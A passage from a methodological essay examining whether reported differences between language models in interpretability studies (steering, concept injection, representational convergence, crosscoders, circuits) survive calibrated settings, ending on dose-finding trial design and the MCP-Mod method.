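| Number words in order | 65% (10%) | 55% (7%) | 82% (3%) |
| Digits shuffled | 44% (10%) | 36% (87%) | 62% (10%) |
| Letters shuffled | 49% (7%) | 30% (23%) | 58% (3%) |
| Number words shuffled | 58% (27%) | 27% (73%) | 39% (50%) |

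All the models did much better than chance (about 10%), but calibration did not produce a stable ranking. Llama beat Qwen only when the labels were digits in order. With shuffled number words, Qwen also beat Gemma. The injection was the same in every row, so these reversals come from the answer labels. A researcher who tried only one set of labels could have reported any of three rankings. The false alarm rates are rough because each comes from 30 prompts, but Llama's rise from 3% to 87% is too large to be chance.

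The percentages also describe only each model's best concepts, because Zou and colleagues screened a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately. If one model's vocabulary offers more candidates, its best 300 may look better even when the typical concept is no easier to detect. Zou and colleagues did not screen the random directions used as a control, which makes the contrast with concept vectors look larger. This might matter in Llama, where random directions averaged 6.7% accuracy, but it can't matter much in Gemma, where 600 of them gave an accuracy of 0.00%.

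The settings also make the task very different from Lindsey's. A vector five times as long as the stream, and at right angles to it, turns the stream by 79 degrees, so little of the original word remains. To check that the models weren't simply detecting an odd word, Zou and colleagues put the concept's own word in the text without an injection, and accuracy was at most about 11%. But they tested no strength below the full length of the stream, and their best layers were at or near the beginning of the models, while Lindsey's was two thirds of the way through. Success in the two tasks may depend on different mechanisms.

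Together, these studies are good evidence that some language models' answers can depend on an injection into their activations, including where it was or which concept it contained. Zou and colleagues' task provides the best support, because neither the visible text nor a general push towards "yes" reveals the right position. The evidence that some models are better at this than others is much weaker. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best among the Claude models when each model was tested at its best setting, but Lindsey warns that these models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The order of Qwen, Llama and Gemma changes with the prompt or the answer labels, so the current results don't support a general ranking of their ability to introspect.

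## When similarity scores, crosscoders and circuits create the difference

Researchers also compare models without steering them. They score how similar two models' activations are, search for features that only one model has, or trace which components produce a behaviour. Most of these methods have no steering coefficient that could be mismatched between models, but their settings can still create or hide a difference.

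### Whether larger models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if one processes text and another processes images. To test it, researchers run images through a vision model and their captions through a language model, then check whether images that are close together in the first model have captions that are close together in the second.

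One common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Each model yields a table K of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. After centring, CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

Another score, neighbour overlap, is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that width and depth inflate such scores. Unrelated activations do not have a CKA of zero. If someone shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the images, the expected score is

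√(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and D is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 in both models gives 0.10, and 400 gives 0.39. Wider models have room for a higher effective dimension, so they can look more alike by chance. The expected neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours, whatever the width.

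Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they score every pair and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs to choose from, with 144 for two 12-layer models and 1,024 for two 32-layer models. Choosing the highest score inflates the result, just as picking the best of many layers does for steering.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects in four steps:

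1. Score every pair of layers with the correct captions and keep the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle at every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of these highest scores exceed.
4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, and that most of the apparent global convergence came from the models' width and depth.

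The drop is large, but a correlation of 0.45 remains. That figure is uncertain because the pairs include only 12 language models. For 12 independent models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.81, which is consistent with anything from no trend to a strong one.

#### Two replies

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixes two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 inputs, and counted the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with model size.

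They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models, and the rise flattened at both scales. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on distances. However, their strict settings require lengths to match very closely. A 10% difference in length leaves a link with 91% of its weight at the loosest setting, 39% at the next and less than 0.01% at the one after that. Models whose distances agreed to within 10% would score well at the loosest setting but could score close to zero at the third.

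The evidence for global convergence is also weaker than it looks. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the measure meant to capture global structure mostly captures local structure. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size.

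Their other criticism is of calibration itself. The threshold τ tends to be set by the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model's is 0.36 with a threshold of 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.15, so the larger model now scores lower. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the trend kept its sign. Global convergence therefore remains an open question, and both the original rise and its disappearance depend on how researchers choose layers.

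The number of inputs also affects neighbour overlap. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that overlap collapsed on larger sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues attribute part of this collapse to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the score measures agreement at a much finer scale on the larger set.

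### Features that seem to exist in only one model

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes both models' activations with one list of feature activations, f_j, but gives each feature a separate vector in each model. If a feature's vector is close to zero in a base model and long in its chat version, researchers may conclude that chat training added the feature. They measure this by

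Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

where d_chat and d_base are the feature's two vectors. Δ is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0.5 for an equally shared one and 0 for one found only in the base model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the usual training method can produce false chat-only features. The method minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which keeps the description sparse:

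λ · Σ f_j · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The crosscoder's training penalty rises by the same amount for each unit of vector length, however useful that length is. In a simplified case, a concept adds a vector of length a to a model's activations whenever its feature has an activation of 1. Training then gives the crosscoder's vector the length w that minimises (a − w)² + λw, which is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. If λ = 0.4 and the concept's vector has length 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the crosscoder's vectors have lengths 0.8 and 0. Δ is then 1, although the concept is present in both models. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

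The penalty can also split a shared concept in two. The penalty is the same for one shared feature with a length of 0.8 in each model as for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire together, each with a length of 0.8, so it doesn't favor the shared version. When the concept is split, which the paper calls latent decoupling, it looks like two differences between the models.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues scaled the chat vector of each supposedly chat-only feature to best fit the base model's activations, then divided that scaling factor by the one for the chat model. A ratio near zero supports the chat-only label, and a ratio near one contradicts it. They repeated the calculation separately for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. Shrinkage raises the ratio for the missed part, and decoupling raises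 it for the reconstructed part.

In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder labelled chat-only failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak vector to zero, and splitting a concept uses two of those activations instead of one. Most of the chat-only features that this crosscoder found passed the test.

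A causal test supported this result. Minder and colleagues added features' chat vectors to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the output to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they scored, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, a high Δ did not identify the more important features. With all the features, though, the two crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured the difference between the models about as well as the BatchTopK one, but labeled the wrong features chat-only.

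BatchTopK does not fully solve the problem. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, and BatchTopK crosscoders found features that affected the trained behaviour in only four of them. The paper also tests its own method on models that do not meaningfully differ, a control that more comparisons need. The relative lengths of the features in this control stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

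#### Models with different architectures

A standard crosscoder tends to favour shared features, which is a further problem when comparing unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some features for each model and prevent them from contributing to the other (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*). On synthetic data with known answers, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives.

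In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the method found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Steering with these features changed the models' answers as expected, which is good evidence that each feature matters in its own model. However, the number of exclusive features is little evidence of how much the models differ, because the researchers decide how many to reserve.

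To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated it into the other model with a separately trained linear map, steered both models, and had a language model judge how similar the results were. A feature that fails to transfer may be exclusive, but a poor translation or a badly matched steering strength could also cause the failure.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models on the same billion tokens. One was dense, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Using a crosscoder, they classified 3,226 features as specific to the dense model, 910 as specific to the mixture-of-experts model and 18,940 as shared. They conclude from these counts that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer unique features.

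The paper used BatchTopK, which should prevent the worst L1 artefacts, but it also penalised a designated group of shared features less than all other features. Earlier work had set the ratio of the two penalties at 0.1 to 0.2. That range reconstructed these models poorly, so the paper raised the ratio to about 0.7. If the penalties still act alongside BatchTopK, as the description suggests, some pressure to shrink vectors remains. The paper does not report the test that Minder and colleagues used to catch false labels.

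The cut-off is also loose. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature dense-only when Δ is above 0.7, while Minder and colleagues require 0.9 for a chat-only feature. At 0.7, the feature's vector in the mixture-of-experts model can be up to 60% as long as in the dense model, compared with 20% at 0.9. If the two models shared every feature but the dense model's activations were twice as long, every feature would have a Δ of 0.75 and count as dense-only. This problem is similar to the mismatch of scale in steering. Chaudhari and colleagues do not say whether the two models' activations had similar lengths.

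Independently trained models have unrelated coordinates, so a feature that both models share would normally have a cosine near zero between its two vectors. Chaudhari and colleagues nevertheless treat a cosine near zero as a sign that the crosscoder has overcounted shared features. Their design also forces each designated shared feature to use the same vector in both models, which is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version but hard to justify for independently trained models.

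The counts of 3,226 and 910 are therefore weak evidence about the two architectures. Training two dense models from different random seeds and counting the "unique" features the crosscoder assigns to each would provide a useful baseline.

### Conflicting circuits in one model

Researchers have measured how much circuit analyses of a single model can disagree. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a behaviour. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, which completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with uninformative values. The circuit's faithfulness is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one that survives the ablation.

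The original study of this circuit reported a faithfulness of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit with small changes to the method. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, median faithfulness rose well above 100%, even though this method matched the proposed circuit more closely. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, lowered the scores.

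Even the order of averaging can change the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first, then dividing the circuit's average by the model's, gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, for an average of 137.5%.

Some of these choices change the question researchers are asking. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model, compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only information about token positions. Replacing its activation with zeros destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another prompt leaves the information intact, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection does not belong. Each answer is correct for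 its method, so two researchers could correctly find different circuits in identical models.

#### A grid of 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens, again using GPT-2 small and the task of completing the sentence with the right name. Before running the main analysis, Mahale registered a grid of published options for seven choices, including the search objective, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the threshold for including connections. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

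A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how large the circuit is. Two randomly chosen specifications gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that a large circuit in the early layers produces the behaviour, and the next most common (28.5%) was that a small circuit in the late layers does. Standardising the evaluation metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, a larger reduction than standardising any other single choice achieved. Changing the random seed, which here selected the prompts, made almost no difference, so repeating one analysis with new seeds would make the result look more stable than it is.

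Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When size was removed from the statement and only circuits of equal size were compared, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%. But this average combines very different cases. The next table gives this rate at selected sizes for discovered circuits and for random circuits of the same size.

| Connections in circuit | Specifications | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
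|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Circuits with 10,000 connections always led to the same statement, and they make up over a third of the equal-sized pairs. Without them, the average disagreement would be well above 27.1%. Disagreement of around 45% is more typical for circuits small enough to be useful as explanations.

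Discovered circuits were still more stable than random ones overall. With size fixed and left out of the statement, disagreement was 27.1% for discovered circuits and 38.2% for random ones, so the search methods do find real information about the model. The order reverses in the middle of the table because large random circuits touch nearly every component and so always produce the same statement, which is not a useful kind of stability.

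The grid may exaggerate how much careful researchers would disagree. It gives every combination equal weight, although options that are sensible separately may be poor together. Specifications that used one metric, comprehensiveness, almost always yielded a circuit, so they make up 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. The study also covers only one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run the planned replication on Pythia-160m.

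#### What a difference between models has to exceed

A difference between models has to exceed the disagreement among analyses of one model. In Mahale's data, 47.9% of specifications pointed to early layers, 8.5% to middle layers and 43.6% to late layers, so two randomly chosen analyses of GPT-2 would disagree about the layers 57.3% of the time. Suppose the same grid, run on another model, pointed to early layers in 30% of cases, middle layers in 10% and late layers in 60%. Two analyses of that model would disagree 54% of the time, making the average disagreement within a model 55.7%. An analysis of one model and an analysis of the other would disagree 58.6% of the time, so the difference between the models adds only about 3 points.

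Using the same settings for both models removes some of this noise, but a single comparison is still unreliable because the models may react differently to a setting. It would be better to run both models through the whole grid of settings and see how often the difference has the same direction. If a behaviour appears earlier in model A than in model B under most settings, the claim no longer depends on one researcher's choice of settings.

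### When the selection rule decides the answer

The concept-steering study by Wu and colleagues includes two examples of how the rule for selecting neurons can determine what researchers find. The first concerns neurons that respond to numbers. Some respond more strongly to larger numbers, while others have a bell-shaped response that peaks at a particular number, such as 18. Wu and colleagues showed 17 models the numbers from 1 to 40 and looked for the neurons that tracked them best.

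When they ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, they found no bell-shaped ones among the top neurons in any model. This ranking almost guarantees that result, because a neuron whose response peaks halfway through the range has a correlation close to zero. They then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve predicted their responses, which allows for a peak. Bell-shaped neurons made up 43% of the new top 30 in Llama-3.1-70B and 40% in Mistral-Small-24B, but at most 10% in any Qwen model.

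The poor setting made all 17 models look alike, so here it hid a difference instead of creating one. How much of the new difference is due to model family is uncertain. Bell-shaped neurons made up 23% of the top 30 neurons in Gemma-2-9B but none in Gemma-2-27B, and 30 neurons is a small sample. Every model had some bell-shaped neurons, including those with none in the top 30.

In the second example, Wu and colleagues identified the neurons most important for Chinese or English, switched them off, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language. They first ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much a neuron affects the model's predictions. Switching off the Chinese neurons harmed predictions of Chinese text more than English text in all 17 models, but switching off the English neurons reliably harmed English more in only five.

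When Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how strongly they fired for each language, the selective damage was significant in seven of nine models for Chinese and seven of nine for English. They call this a reversal of the asymmetry, although these counts are tied. From the earlier result alone, someone could conclude that models have a separate system for Chinese but not for English.

Some of the original asymmetry could also arise if Chinese predictions are easier to damage, which would make the Chinese effect look larger and the English effect smaller. Adding the two effects cancels out this difference in fragility, and the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. The models therefore seem to have some language-specific neurons, but the test used only 12 held-out sentences per language, too few to say much about how the models differ.

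One result did hold in every model. Wu and colleagues could predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activations at its name. They attribute this stability to not intervening on the model or selecting neurons, but that can't be the whole explanation, because CKA does neither and its scores still rose with width. The result is also more secure because they tested their predictions on cities left out of the fitting and found almost no accuracy when they shuffled the coordinates.

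## How often reported differences turn out to be artefacts

Nobody knows how often a reported difference between models is an artefact. The cases so far show that settings can create, hide or distort a difference. To estimate a rate, somebody would have to recheck a representative set of published comparisons and count how many fail. Nobody seems to have done this for interpretability claims.

The closest thing to a count of these artefacts is *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about existing AI models. A language model extracted them from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. Most of the 2025 findings concern a single model and a single dataset, so comparisons between models are probably a minority. The catalogue also doesn't test whether the findings hold. Moshkovitz, Srinivas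 and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 617 papers on explaining AI models. They found that 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to check whether explanations were faithful to the model, but they deliberately did not judge whether those checks were sound.

### The cases so far

The next table sorts eleven cases from earlier sections by what happened to them.

| Outcome | Reported pattern | What happened |
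|---|---|---|
| Artefact produced on purpose | Steering works better in larger Qwen3 models (Wu and colleagues) | No significant trend remained under a stricter test with tuned settings |
| Artefact produced on purpose | Gemma-3-1B does not respond to SAE steering (Joshi and colleagues) | It responded at 100 times the coefficient |
| Artefact produced on purpose | Chat training adds thousands of features to Gemma 2 2B (Minder and colleagues) | Most of the features failed a check for false labels |
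| Published, later withdrawn | Each model has its own constant ratio between steering effects in agents and in chat (Pinto) | The ratio changed with steering strength |
| Published, later withdrawn | Steering takes the same route in three models (Luo and colleagues) | The reference cases did not reproduce |
| Partly survived | Vision and language models converge as they become more capable (Huh and colleagues) | The trend held for one similarity score and weakened by about half for another |
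| Partly survived | Function vectors fall short in many models (Da Silva and colleagues) | Tuning removed two fifths of the failures |
| Survived calibration | Steering moves two of four models about twice as far as the others (*How Far Can You Steer?*) | The gap appeared with settings tuned for each model |
| Survived calibration | Llama needs more steering as an agent than in chat, while other models need less (Pinto) | The contrast appeared in full sweeps, but Llama's shift is uncertain |
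| Not yet rechecked | Steering weakens in larger Llama 2 models (Ali and colleagues) | Nobody has matched the relative strength |
| Not yet rechecked | Llama-3.3-70B resists steering more than smaller models (McKenzie and colleagues) | Nobody has published a comparison at matched depth |

Researchers produced the first three artefacts to show that they can occur, so they should not be counted in a failure rate. The two differences that survived came from studies that calibrated from the start, and Da Silva and colleagues ran the original and the tuned settings in the same study. Luo and colleagues withdrew a claim about a similarity, which failed on new data rather than at new settings.

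That leaves only two published patterns that someone later rechecked with better settings: Pinto's ratio and the convergence of vision and language models. Two cases are too few to estimate even a rough rate.

### Why more cases of this kind would not help

A longer list would still be misleading, because auditors don't choose claims at random. Suppose a fifth of all reported differences are artefacts, and artefacts are three times as likely as sound claims to be audited because they look suspicious. Then 43% of the audited claims are artefacts. If auditors publish 80% of the audits that find an artefact and 40% of those that find nothing wrong, 60% of the published audits report an artefact, three times the true rate.

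I made these numbers up, but both biases are plausible.

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe a preference for publishing positive results in both machine learning and psychology. For an audit, a positive result means finding that a reported difference is an artefact, so this preference may favour the publication of audits that find artefacts.

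Some selection works in the other direction, because auditors can rerun a study only if its code and models are available, and researchers who release both may be more careful than average. The two withdrawn claims in the table came to light because their authors kept unusually full records. Pinto's release lists all 47 preregistered designs and shows which ones Pinto scored. Luo and colleagues list their aborted runs, including one that stopped because its statistical power was 0.887, below the 0.90 they had required. A tally of known failures therefore over-represents the researchers who are most open about their failures.

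Audits can contain artefacts too. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) criticises how five published papers report their evaluations of sparse autoencoders, and describes a mistake in its own software. A comparison of two corpus sizes in Gemma 2 used two sets of features with only 7 of 240 in common, so a difference between the sets looked like an effect of corpus size. The software now blocks any comparison in which the sets share less than 80% of their features.

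New outlets may make it easier to publish an audit that finds nothing wrong. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a reproducibility challenge in 2026 that invited better-tuned baselines and welcomed negative results. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is an official track of the 2026 conference. But BlackboxNLP's participants choose which papers to test, so their results won't show how often reported differences are artefacts either.

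### What reproduction studies have found

Most of the alarming percentages in reproduction studies of interpretability do not measure how often claims are false. A study's code may fail to run, a rerun may give different numbers, or the conclusion may be wrong, and any one of these problems can occur without the others.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator called MechEvalAgent that reruns a project's code and works through a checklist. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 published by human researchers. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure.

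Most of these were failures to run, because of problems such as missing packages and model-loading errors. One published project included a notebook file that would not open because it lacked a closing bracket. The reproducibility checks also cover duplicated code, and human reviewers agreed with the evaluator on that item in only 30% to 40% of cases. A project failed an item if it failed in any of three runs, which raises the figure further.

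A rerun can fail to match the original numbers without undermining the claim. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, an AI agent found a correlation of 0.66 using only the first 20 examples. The evaluator reran the analysis on all the examples and got 0.72. This counted as a failure because the numbers differed by more than 5%, even though the rerun gave the stronger result.

The statistical checks matter more for comparisons between models. Four of the ten human-written projects and all twenty by AI agents failed the item that requires error bars or another measure of uncertainty. Without one, readers can't tell whether a difference between two models exceeds the noise. No item on the checklist covers whether a comparison used matched settings, so the study doesn't show how often mismatched settings mislead.

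Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, chose 16 recent interpretability papers and asked three AI systems to test a claim from each without seeing the paper or its code. Human experts gave the team's own system, also called Mechanist, average scores of 83% to 92% on its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. These scores measure how well the system did the work, so they don't show what share of the claims held up. A reproduction that contradicted the original paper could still score well if the system explained the discrepancy plausibly.

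Mechanist calibrated steering strength on held-out data, while Claude Code, a general coding agent, used a fixed coefficient. If Claude Code had found no effect, its settings could have been the reason, so a failed reproduction needs as much scrutiny as the original claim.

#### A rhyme-planning result in smaller models

One reproduction study does test whether a finding carries over to other models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. When they changed the features for a planned rhyme word at the preceding line break, the line ended differently, but the same change at other positions had no effect. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated this test on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, feature set and rhyme.

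In every combination, the intervention worked at only one position, as it had in Claude. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, and changing the line break did not affect the rhyme. Only two combinations shifted the probabilities enough to change the text.

These results could arise because small models don't plan rhymes or because of the settings used. Anthropic had not published a steering strength, and the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across Jacopin's combinations. In one combination, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold and injecting another raised it 33,860-fold, so an unlucky choice of feature could have made that model look unresponsive.

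Jacopin's last test is more convincing because it uses neither features nor a steering strength. Jacopin replaced the whole residual stream at the line break, at every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is good evidence that these small models keep little or no plan at the line break. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation. That seems right, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger and the original method for finding features was different.

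### Equal tuning in machine learning

Machine learning offers an older reference class. Between about 2017 and 2020, several groups retested reported improvements after giving the competing methods equal tuning.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) extensively tuned several recurrent networks, then the usual design for language models. A standard LSTM, which dates from the 1990s, outperformed newer architectures that had supposedly surpassed it. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat an early version.

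Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. For years, papers had reported large gains over older methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) likewise found that these gains were marginal at best when the methods were compared under equal conditions.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* that chance could also produce a gap in results. They ran one algorithm repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The averages of two groups of five runs differed enough to look as if they came from different algorithms.

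In a 2021 review of this literature, Bell and Kampman wrote that reported gains often came from changes in hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, rather than the ideas the papers credited. This makes it more plausible that settings also explain many differences in steering, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

One reason is that researchers who propose a new method want it to do better, so they tend to tune it more thoroughly than the methods they compare it with. Researchers who compare Llama with Qwen often have no favourite. Their settings may still suit one model better, usually because they developed the method on that model, but the bias is less systematic.

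Real differences are also more likely between language models than between two variants of a training method. Llama and Qwen learned from different data and went through different post-training, so they are unlikely to respond identically to everything. The machine learning audits covered fields where people already suspected a problem, so they have the same selection bias as the audits of steering.

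### A census that would give a rate

A modest study could replace these guesses. Wang and colleagues have built a database of about 13,000 interpretability papers and research posts, which could serve as the list to sample from. The census would have four steps:

1. Find the claims that one named model responds more strongly than another to an intervention. Draw them in random order, with at most one from each paper.
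2. Repeat each comparison at its original settings. Record separately any claim whose code won't run or whose difference doesn't appear, and continue until 30 differences have reproduced.
3. Run both models over a range of layers and strengths published in advance. Choose each model's settings on held-out data and measure the difference on new data.
4. Apply one definition of failure to every claim.

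Under a workable definition, a claimed difference would fail if the 95% interval for the calibrated difference lay entirely below half the reported one, hold if the interval lay entirely above half, and otherwise be unresolved. The unresolved category is necessary because a noisy recheck can make any difference non-significant, as in Wu and colleagues' factor decomposition.

If 12 of the 30 claims failed, the estimated rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%. That would rule out both "hardly any" and "nearly all", but it couldn't distinguish a quarter from a half. With 120 claims and the same proportion of failures, the interval would narrow to about 32% to 49%. Unresolved claims add uncertainty. If 12 of the 30 failed and 6 were unresolved, the share of artefacts in the sample could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

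Two people should classify each claim independently and then settle their disagreements. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a census of research on AI systems that improve themselves, shows how much this can matter. It found evaluations that were independent of the process used to select the system in 41% of the papers in a sample with adjudicated coding, but in 64% of the other papers. A language model could do the first pass, though its accuracy also needs checking. Moshkovitz and colleagues' model agreed with them on 22 of 25 answers (88%), which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 70% to 96%.

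The work is feasible. Bai and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 3.35 hours on each human-written project, so reviewing 30 projects would take about 100 hours, not counting sweeps. AI agents could run most of the sweeps, as long as the plan specifies the settings instead of letting an agent pick one coefficient.

The census would cover only models with public weights, because outsiders can't change the activations of closed models. *Modelpedia* contains almost no findings from internal interventions on them. The resulting rate would therefore not apply to claims such as those about Claude's ability to report injected concepts, which only Anthropic can recheck in full.

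## What dose-finding trials do about the same problem

A trial that compares one dose of a drug with a placebo can show that the drug works, but not whether half the dose would work just as well. Drug developers learned this partly from their mistakes, because companies often first sold drugs at doses well past the point where the benefit levels off. For example, excessive doses of thiazide diuretics for high blood pressure disturbed patients' potassium levels. The first approved dose of the AIDS drug AZT was also too high, and later studies found that lower doses worked equally well and were far easier to tolerate.

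Both cases come from ICH's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), usually called E4. ICH is the body through which regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common requirements. According to E4, doses often ended up too high because researchers raised them until patients responded. Many patients improve over time anyway, so researchers tend to attribute the improvement to the last and highest dose.

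### Four ways to vary the dose

E4 describes four trial designs that can produce a dose-response curve.

| Design | What patients receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel groups | Each group gets one fixed dose, assigned at random | It shows the average curve, not how individuals respond |
| Crossover | Each patient gets several doses in random order | One dose may still be acting when the next begins |
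| Forced titration | Every patient moves through the same rising doses | A higher dose can't be told apart from a longer time on the drug |
| Optional titration | Each patient's dose rises until a set response or side effect | Patients who respond poorly end up on the highest doses |

Optional titration can produce a false inverted U, in which the highest doses seem to work worse than the middle ones only because the patients who reach them are the hardest to treat. A steering researcher would get the same false curve by raising the coefficient separately for each prompt until the model complied, then plotting compliance against the final coefficient. Real inverted U's also occur, and in those cases the parallel design protects against missing an effective dose.

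ICH asks for at least two active doses besides placebo, preferably more, over as wide a range as is practical and safe. Even then, it is "all too common" to find at the end of a trial that every dose was on the plateau or that none was high enough. E4 suggests a planned interim analysis to catch this while the doses can still be changed.

The guideline also suggests that comparing two drugs by their whole dose-response curves may be more valid and informative than comparing them at single doses, although in 1994 this was "not yet a common design". The same advice applied to steering would be to compare two models across a range of settings, on the view that one setting cannot show what differs between them.

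### MCP-Mod, step by step

A trial with a few doses leaves gaps in the curve, and researchers have to assume a shape to fill them. If they try several shapes after seeing the data and keep the best, they will sometimes find a convincing curve in noise. Bornkamp, Bretz and Pinheiro (2013), in *Efficient statistical methodology for model-based design and analysis*, present a method that addresses this, called MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling). They wrote the document for the drug company Novartis to ask the European regulator to endorse the method. It has five steps:

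1. Before the trial, list several plausible curve shapes.
2. For each shape, work out the weighted sum of the group averages that would best detect it.
3. After the trial, test all the weighted sums together, with a threshold that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at a chosen level, such as 5%. Stop if none passes.
4. Choose the best-fitting shape among those that passed, or average over several.
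5. Fit that curve and read off the target dose, such as the smallest dose with a worthwhile effect.

The weights in step 2 are called a contrast. With equal groups, each dose's weight is proportional to the response that the shape predicts there, minus the average predicted response over all the doses. The weights therefore sum to zero, and a flat curve gives a contrast of zero apart from noise. The test statistic is

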